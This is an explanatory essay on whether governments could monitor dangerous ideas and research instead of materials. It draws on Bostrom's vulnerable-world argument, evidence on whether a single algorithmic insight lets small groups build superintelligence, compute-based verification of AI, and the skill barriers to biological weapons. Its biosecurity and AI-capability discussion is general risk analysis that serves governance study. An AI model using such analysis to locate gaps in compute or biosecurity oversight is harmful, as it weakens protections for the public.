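# Monitoring dangerous ideas and research rather than materials and hardware

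## What does it mean to watch ideas instead of materials?

In arms control, governments limit dangerous technologies and check that others keep to the limits. Nearly all of it concerns physical things. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, governments decide who may handle samples of lethal pathogens, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips. Knowledge control means restricting or monitoring what people research, publish, teach or tell one another, rather than what they own.

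Interest in monitoring ideas comes from a worry that the scarce ingredient of a future catastrophe may be knowledge rather than materials or hardware. Suppose a small group could make a biological weapon with equipment that thousands of laboratories already own, once its members knew how. Or suppose a rival state could reach superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at practically every intellectual task, by making one change of method on computers it already had. An inspector counting flasks or chips would see nothing unusual in either case.

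Bill Joy (2000), a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early statement of the worry in an essay for *Wired* magazine. He argued that the dangerous uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials, so the world faced "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He pointed out that ideas need no mining or refining and that anyone can copy them. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He admitted that checking compliance would reduce privacy and would have to cover cyberspace as well as laboratories. Six months later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

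### How inspectors watch a material

Nuclear safeguards are the most exact form of materials monitoring. A state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then count fuel rods and containers, take their own measurements and compare the results with the operator's records to check for missing items, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. The IAEA (2014) has committed to keeping this accountancy at the core of its safeguards.

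Nuclear inspectors measure material in "significant quantities", and nobody has a comparable unit for ideas. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb, allowing for processing losses. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the IAEA bases its timetable on these figures, since inspectors must visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. If the agency halved the plutonium figure to 4 kilograms, the value the US Department of Energy uses, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often.

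Advocates of chip controls make much the same case for computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the inputs to AI by how easily outsiders can detect them, whether a government can keep people from getting them, how well they can be measured, and how few suppliers make them. It rates chips high on all four. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in large data centers. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, and it needs machines that only ASML builds. The paper rates algorithms as hard to detect and hard to keep from people. It also says that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought "rightly" limit how far anyone may govern the people who invent algorithms.

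Monitoring materials works less well for pathogens, because a laboratory that can build an organism from its published genome doesn't need a stored sample. Lewis, Millett and colleagues observed in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that the main security concern in biology was shifting from materials to information, while biosecurity practice still concentrated on materials.

Material control depends on scarcity. While an input is rare, an inspector can infer something about a person's intentions from his having it. Once everyone has it, its presence no longer distinguishes a bomb-maker's workshop from any other. Scarcity also helps explain how the nuclear regime has survived the spread of nuclear physics. Sastry and colleagues point to historical cases in which access to weapons-design information was not enough to produce a weapon. With AI the protection is weaker. A trained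 model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can run it with far less hardware than its developers needed to train it. The number of chips needed for a given capability also keeps falling as hardware improves and algorithmic progress lets developers reach that capability with less computation. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls may therefore influence when a capability spreads, and to whom, rather than whether it does.

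### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what would follow if the scarcity of materials no longer offered any protection. He pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care or wisdom.

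Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if all it took had been a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement.

Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, and that others will soon stumble on it. Few colleagues will stop publishing if he doesn't tell them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he reaches the President, and the government bans nuclear physics outside secure facilities. It cannot explain the ban in public. Students and professors who have lost their field speculate about the reason, and some guess right. One of them publishes out of vanity or principle, or an employee of a government laboratory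 accidentally reveals something, or physicists abroad make the same discovery independently.

The government could restrict the materials instead, but it could not realistically eliminate metal, and people would hide batteries and leave broken glass everywhere. Bostrom expects informant networks, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and savage punishments once a few cities have been destroyed. He calls this the optimistic scenario, since in the pessimistic one order collapses.

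Bostrom draws a general hypothesis from the story. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization almost certain, unless the world has first moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate where their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing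 so badly harmed them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable group of this kind, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

Bostrom thinks easy nukes are only one way a world could be vulnerable. He puts a race to superintelligence in another category, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take risks at everyone's expense. The leader in such a race must launch its AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Watching one's own citizens does little to prevent that, and he suspects it could make conflict between states worse. He thinks such a case requires effective global governance. So even on his account, the lone bioterrorist and the rival state's superintelligence, which people often mention together, need different remedies.

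### What Bostrom claims about surveillance

Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, a *general* ability to protect civilization from whatever technology is invented next would require "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". Preventive policing here means that a state can intercept, with extremely high reliability, anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he finds it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He declines to say whether such surveillance would be desirable overall, noting that he has left its dangers almost entirely undiscussed.

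After Bostrom gave a TED talk in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Bostrom told its reporter that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and conceded "huge downsides". The correction is fair, but his argument still leans toward surveillance. A surveillance system takes years to build, while a discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so he reasons that a state may need the capacity before anyone sees the danger. He suggests that governments could build the system and leave it mostly idle, and he grants that this too would make oppression more likely.

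The surveillance Bostrom describes is aimed at acts. In his paper, software classifies what people wearing his imagined cameras are doing with their hands and what objects are near them, although Cherwell reported that the cameras would look for signs of a black-ball *idea*. Cameras that close would also record every conversation. Bostrom is pessimistic about stopping information itself. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because other people can rediscover whatever a censor removes. He expects policing research to fail as a general solution, so he is a poor source to cite in support of it. He does favor some narrower steps in biology, including background checks, monitoring of scientists inside certain laboratories, and having funders ask whether a finding might help a later terrorist.

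### Hazardous information and practical skill

The usual term for what knowledge control targets is "information hazard", which also comes from Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes falsehoods, though they also cause harm.

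Nick Bostrom distinguishes several forms of information hazard, three of which would require very different kinds of monitoring. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Such data can be guarded somewhat like a material, because their owner can lock up the files and track who opens them. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Knowing that fission could drive a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared physicist, and one person can tell another in a sentence. With an attention hazard, the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them.

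Attention hazards are a problem for anyone who wants to control knowledge, because trying to control it draws attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues give more serious examples. When governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful and began its own program. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start one too.

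Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and by working beside others, and that is hard to convey in writing. Lewis and colleagues note that biologists seldom describe their laboratory skills in their papers, and that this gap may be an important barrier to misuse. Whether a document is dangerous can therefore depend on the reader's skill. Where tacit knowledge matters most, it would be more useful to monitor skilled people than texts.

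### What a watcher could watch

The options run from things that are already public to things that no outsider can see. In rough order of intrusiveness:

1. **Publications.** Reading papers and code that their authors have released invades nobody's privacy. The intrusion begins with prior review, when an authority examines a manuscript before publication and may hold it back. By then the authors, and probably some of their colleagues, know the result.
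2. **Funding.** A funder sees a proposal before the work starts and can simply say no. This misses anyone who pays for the work himself, and a company with its own money.
3. **Research plans.** Internal proposals, laboratory notebooks and lists of planned experiments would show a watcher the work that no grant covers. They would also show him trade secrets, which is one reason Joy expected strong resistance.
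4. **Researchers' employment.** Authorities can run background checks, refuse visas, and record who works with whom. Tacit knowledge is easiest to follow here, since it moves when people move. The burden falls on persons instead of projects, and someone may lose a career because of what he knows.
5. **Private messages.** Colleagues try out ideas on one another long before they write a proposal. To find the few messages that matter, a watcher would have to scan those of a great many people who have done nothing.
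6. **Conversations with AI systems.** People type half-formed thoughts into a chatbot that they have told to nobody. The company that runs it may hold the whole record in one place, so this can be easier to watch than letters between friends, even though it exposes more.
7. **Thought itself.** No agency can read it. A state could only infer it from the other six, or interrogate people. Szilard had his idea on a walk, and at that moment there was no grant, message or manuscript for anyone to inspect.

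### Five conditions

The argument for knowledge control holds only if five things are true together.

1. **Knowledge is the bottleneck.** Someone who learned the secret could act on it, without also needing rare equipment, a large organization or years of practice.
2. **Nobody can police the physical inputs instead.** If some necessary material or machine stays scarce, governments can watch that and leave ideas alone.
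3. **People can recognize a dangerous idea in time.** A reviewer has to see the danger before the idea has spread, and preferably before anyone has done the work.
4. **Watching would catch it.** The idea has to pass through some channel that the watcher covers, in every country where somebody might have it.
5. **The cost is worth bearing.** The cost includes lost discoveries, lost defenses and lost liberty, as well as the risk that officials turn the system to other ends.

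The argument is weaker than it sounds because it needs all five conditions to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them held would be about one in three. They are not independent, though, and easy nukes shows that meeting some of them can make another harder to meet. Bostrom's story stipulates the first two conditions, and it meets the third because Szilard understands the danger immediately. The fourth fails because the ingredients are in every household and the idea is simple, so too many people can find it or pass it on. Knowledge control has better prospects in a middle range of cases, where the idea is hard enough that few people could reach it and those few work in places that someone can observe. The last two conditions also come in degrees. A funder who turns down a handful of proposals a year does little harm and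 so needs to prevent very little to justify doing so, whereas a state that reads everyone's messages would have to prevent a great deal.

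## Could one algorithmic insight let a small group build a superintelligence?

Knowledge is the bottleneck for superintelligence only if a small group with the right idea could do the rest with modest resources. People who worry about this often treat three claims as one. The claims are that researchers with modest resources could find such an idea, that they could test it, and that they could use it to build a superintelligence. The evidence is fairly good for the claim about testing, mixed for the one about discovery and poor for the one about building. The claim about building matters most to anyone deciding what to monitor, because if building a superintelligence still requires a giant data center, inspectors can simply watch data centers.

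Cost here mostly means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A large training run in 2026 takes around 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The human brain as evidence

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) argues that superintelligence could be built cheaply. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never reach superintelligence. He thinks companies compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering because nobody has yet discovered a simpler and far more powerful method.

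His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. So at least one learning algorithm capable of general intelligence exists, but nobody knows how to write it down. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories of how the cortex works.

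Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it. He also expects that going from the point where the new method still looks irrelevant to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most two years. In *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from 2025, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of work.

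The second estimate rests on a difference in how the systems learn. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates human writing, but imitation does little to help it go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding on its own. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far past that level. He expects most of the difficulty to come before the new system does anything impressive. After that, its makers could enlarge it, speed it up and run many copies. He thinks tens of thousands of people and organizations could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

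The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence of how many chips a first, clumsy imitation would need. Byrnes does not defend the figure of one gaming chip in the essay, and says it comes largely from his opinions about what the brain computes. He also presents the figure of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess. He does not think the idea is easy to find, since decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced it.

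### Why hasn't anyone found it already?

A common reply is that somebody would have discovered a much better method by now, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes, who associates this argument with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the profits would be huge. But he lists some that could have come years earlier and didn't, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The proof fits his view that an answer can exist for a long time before anyone finds it, but it also suggests that AI may shorten the wait.

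Other people accept that a better method may exist but expect it to arrive gradually. They argue that someone will have a worse version of the brain's algorithm before anyone has the full one, and that engineers will combine it with LLMs. They also point out that the core of an LLM is simple enough to explain in a short manual, yet turning it into today's models took years of engineering. Evolution also built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful. Byrnes answers that a partial version of the algorithm would do nothing an LLM can't already do, so it would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. Progress after that would be slow only if some obstacle took a long time to remove, and he can't think of one.

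Inefficiency could plausibly keep a small group from being first to use such an insight. Suppose the first working version needs a thousand times more compute than a brain does. Closing that gap might take years, and in the meantime only the owners of large clusters could train it. By the time one gaming chip was enough, big companies would have had similar or better systems for a year or more. Byrnes replies that researchers would make the method efficient early, since nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of work could shorten it to weeks. That would be true of the easy improvements, but LLM developers have wanted faster training for years and have still found improvements one at a time.

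This objection matters most for knowledge control because it changes who would need watching. If large clusters produce the first superintelligence, it will appear in a data center that inspectors can find. Small groups would build theirs later, in a world that already has such systems. Byrnes thinks the decisive idea may come from researchers with toy models and public code, but he doesn't propose policing them. He considers such regulation so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

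### Many ideas are cheap to test

There is better evidence that small groups could test an algorithmic insight. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total compute needed to train all the models its researchers had trained. He also recorded how much hardware they had used.

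By this count, developing the Transformer, the 2017 design that modern LLMs are based on, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, could do that much arithmetic in about 11 hours at full speed.

A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. A limit equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half. Nine needed almost no compute, mainly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but a few of those required many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across machines, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

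Among algorithmic innovations that took a significant amount of compute to test, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is more than a small group is likely to own.

Barnett's figures cover only published experiments, so they omit failed attempts, most of the later work that confirmed an innovation in large models, and methods that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept secret. His totals therefore understate how much computing power researchers used. They may still be higher than what researchers needed, because people with few chips would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

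So a small group can test many ideas. But the inventors of the Transformer worked at Google, and Meta and DeepSeek each needed thousands of chips to turn the innovations on Barnett's list into a leading model.

### Small tests can miss big ideas

A test that uses little compute can also give the wrong answer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes of method had made language models more efficient. They started from Ho and colleagues' (2024) estimate that developers in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than in 2012 to reach the same performance.

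They began with ablation experiments, replacing one modern component of a small Transformer at a time with an older one and measuring how much compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

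Scaling experiments supplied most of the rest. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and compared how quickly each improved with more compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When the team extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the Transformer's advantage was 352-fold. They calculated a further 3.7-fold gain from the "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected how developers divided compute between bigger models and more training text.

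The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule are scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with training compute. The other changes were roughly scale-invariant, saving about the same factor at every size the team tried, and contributed a further 2.6-fold gain. The three figures multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

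These results come from tiny models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The 352-fold advantage is an extrapolation far beyond the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a small error in the slope of the trend would change it a lot. Their analysis also ends in 2023, before the large gains from newer training methods. The direction of the finding is more reliable than its exact size.

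The evidence is discouraging for people with few chips. In runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware. An innovation whose benefit depends on scale may also look modest or even harmful in a small trial, so a small group might test the crucial idea properly on eight chips and still discard it.

### When would sixteen chips be enough?

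If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about 200 years to train it. Each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the sixteen could do 10²² FLOP in about a week, though two or three weeks is more realistic because real training runs fall well short of full speed. A small group could therefore train the model once better methods had cut the required compute 10,000-fold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, that takes log(10,000) / log(*g*) years.

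Estimates of *g* differ enormously, largely because they measure different things:

- Ho and colleagues arrived at about 3 in 2024. They measured the falling cost of predicting text to a given accuracy.
- In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put it at about 6, using a scale of general capability that combines many tests.
- Estimates of 16 to 60 measure catching up, meaning how much less compute a later developer needs to match a result that somebody else reached first. The follower may have learned from the leader's published methods, or trained a model on the leader's outputs.
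- Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, counted only improvements to the core learning method. He thinks that apart from the Transformer these have saved less than tenfold since 2018, which makes *g* about 1.3.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 35 |
| 3-fold | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 |

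Byrnes gives a low figure even though he expects a superintelligence on a gaming chip, because he expects it to come from a different kind of algorithm and thinks researchers quickly get close to the best that any one kind can do. A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, disputes his figure. It credits a single newer training method, Muon, with a twofold saving. It also says that the model family Gopher matched two others on a common test with roughly a tenth of the compute, although nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains why. If that is right, some of the valuable knowledge may be tacit, and a small group could not learn it from a paper.

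GPT-2 is an example of such a decline. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019. Byrnes reports that Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat now matches it for $73, in three hours on eight H100s, which is a 600-fold drop in cost in seven years. As a rough guess, Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to fitting the software to the machines and 8 to better training data. A small group can now reproduce what was once a leading model, but by this accounting, better learning methods were a minor part of the reason.

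### Why scale dependence may break the forecast

The arithmetic depends on a past rate continuing, and scale dependence gives two reasons to doubt that it will. The first is that the measured rate depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same improved kind of Transformer every year with more and more compute. Their methods seem to get 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but show no improvement against an ordinary Transformer, because the developers have discovered nothing new. In that case, the compute needed to match today's model would never fall. Part of the historical rate may likewise come from old ideas yielding larger gains as training runs got bigger.

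The other reason is that each success makes further reductions harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new idea cuts the compute needed tenfold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but that this saving shrinks by a factor of 1.8 for every tenfold drop in compute. Four such ideas would bring the requirement down from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10²³, rather than the 10²² they would reach if the savings didn't shrink. That much compute would take sixteen H100s more than four months at full speed. At 10²² FLOP, another idea of this kind would save nothing.

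Neither reason rules out a fast decline. Some ideas may work just as well at small scale, and researchers short of chips would look for those. Scale dependence also has no bearing on Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, which would follow a different, unmeasured curve. And every figure in the table is for a capability that already exists. Nobody knows how much compute the first superintelligence will take, so nobody can say when the requirement would start falling toward sixteen chips.

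### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some information about Anthropic's on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

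Measuring only how well a model predicts text misses some of that progress. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Conversely, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the independent evaluator METR estimates that text prediction at OpenAI has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, but capabilities have not sped up to match.

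Kaplan's disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to control AI by counting chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more compute. He guessed that a model as good as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the best methods of 2026.

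The disclosure is strong evidence that ideas matter, but it does little to show that a small group could build a superintelligence. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP still takes 10,000 times the compute that sixteen H100s can provide in a week, not counting the experiments that came before it. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### When AI systems have the ideas

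The evidence so far mostly concerns insights that people had, but AI systems now produce some insights too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but it counts against Byrnes's 2025 prediction that LLMs would remain research tools, much like programming software.

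Discovery would then depend less on rare talent and more on how many AI researchers a group can run, which again depends on its supply of chips. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, expects AI to speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the extreme case, called a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

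*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that scale dependence is probably only a small obstacle to such an explosion. It looks like an obstacle because past gains came while training runs were growing. In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The newer model would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the 2025 methods, so the company reports a gain of about threefold. Part of that gain comes from the bigger run, and at the 2025 scale the 2026 methods might give a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is small because a company compares models trained only a short time apart, with similar amounts of compute. Davidson asks companies to publish the real numbers.

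His argument applies to a company that already has a large cluster, but not to the owner of sixteen chips, who has to scale a method down from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²², a 10,000-fold reduction instead of a threefold one. An AI researcher that anyone could download would make discovery easier for small groups too, but they would still have few chips to run it and test its proposals.

Anthropic treats its methods as worth hiding. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers have their own data centers. A rival company or state that already owns the chips might lack only the method, which it could steal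 or rediscover. A small group would still lack the chips, unless Byrnes is right about how few it needs.

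## Is written knowledge enough to make a biological weapon?

Biology has no equivalent of a giant data center for inspectors to watch. The equipment is common, public databases hold the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and companies sell DNA made to order. Laboratories can increasingly make their own DNA on a benchtop machine (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Some people conclude that knowledge is the last barrier to a biological weapon, and that most of that knowledge is already published.

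Several scholars who have studied real weapons programs think written knowledge is not enough to make a biological weapon. They think the main barrier is tacit knowledge, together with the teamwork and organization that let a group use what its members know.

### Why weapons programs disappoint

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, examined past programs, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that a program could have the right information and experts and still fail. Much depended on how managers organized the work and whether scientists could learn from one another. Her 2015 book, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, describes the work as slow and expensive, with results that rarely met expectations however much a government invested. In a George Mason University podcast (2024), she argued that AI doesn't remove the barrier, because new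 tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Kathleen Vogel studied a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan and also concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough.

Physicists also once underestimated how hard it would be to build a nuclear weapon. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller not to bother joining the Los Alamos laboratory because a bomb would be so simple to design. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be minor. According to Physics Today, MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge strictly, as knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. They argued that such skill could die out if designers stopped practicing it, and that a later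 generation would then have to reinvent much of the bomb. That might not take long, since young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s produced a plausible design from public sources.

States with weapons programs wanted biological agents that they could produce in bulk, store and aim. Those requirements matter less for a virus that spreads by itself, so causing a pandemic may be easier than the record of state programs suggests.

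### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons program yet discovered outside a state, according to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*. It had money, its own laboratories and members with scientific degrees. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to produce and release biological agents but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult failed despite "impressive resources" and dedicated personnel.

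Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult and thought practical experience was part of the explanation. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, as reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology, which takes different skills. Danzig thought that a trained chemist, by contrast, could follow a recipe. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin, which it used in a 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway that killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000.

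Aum is good evidence that money and degrees are not enough, but it is a single case that predates cheap DNA synthesis. According to Fox News, Danzig's study also concluded that even a bumbling group can succeed with persistence and luck, because it has time for trial and error. Bleek likewise found that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. A lack of skill slows a group down, and police may catch it in the meantime, but a group that keeps practicing will probably improve.

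### Two viruses rebuilt from published sequences

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's laboratory at Stony Brook University in New York reported making infectious poliovirus from a published genome and DNA ordered from a company. In 2017 it emerged that David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta had rebuilt horsepox, a smallpox relative thought to be extinct, for about $100,000.

These experiments confirm that a laboratory can make some viruses without a stored sample. They provide much less evidence about the skill required, and neither shows what a beginner could do, because Wimmer and Evans had each spent decades working on the same family of viruses. Vogel, who studied the polio experiment, argued that it depended on craft skills that even experienced scientists found hard to reproduce from the published account.

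### Which skills take years?

People disagree partly because they use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different things. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They write for SecureBio, which works to prevent engineered pandemics.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
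| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a barrier but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They point to the thousands of students, some still in high school, who enter a yearly competition to engineer living things. But those students usually have teachers, equipment and teammates, which someone working in secret would lack.

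### Can AI supply the missing skill?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, were randomly assigned to use either LLMs and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instruction apart from training in safety and in using LLMs. The people judging the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

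Four people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without them. The LLM group did somewhat better at keeping cells alive (68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent), but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

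The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27 per cent would finish with LLMs and 12 per cent without. One of the researchers, writing for METR, reported that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

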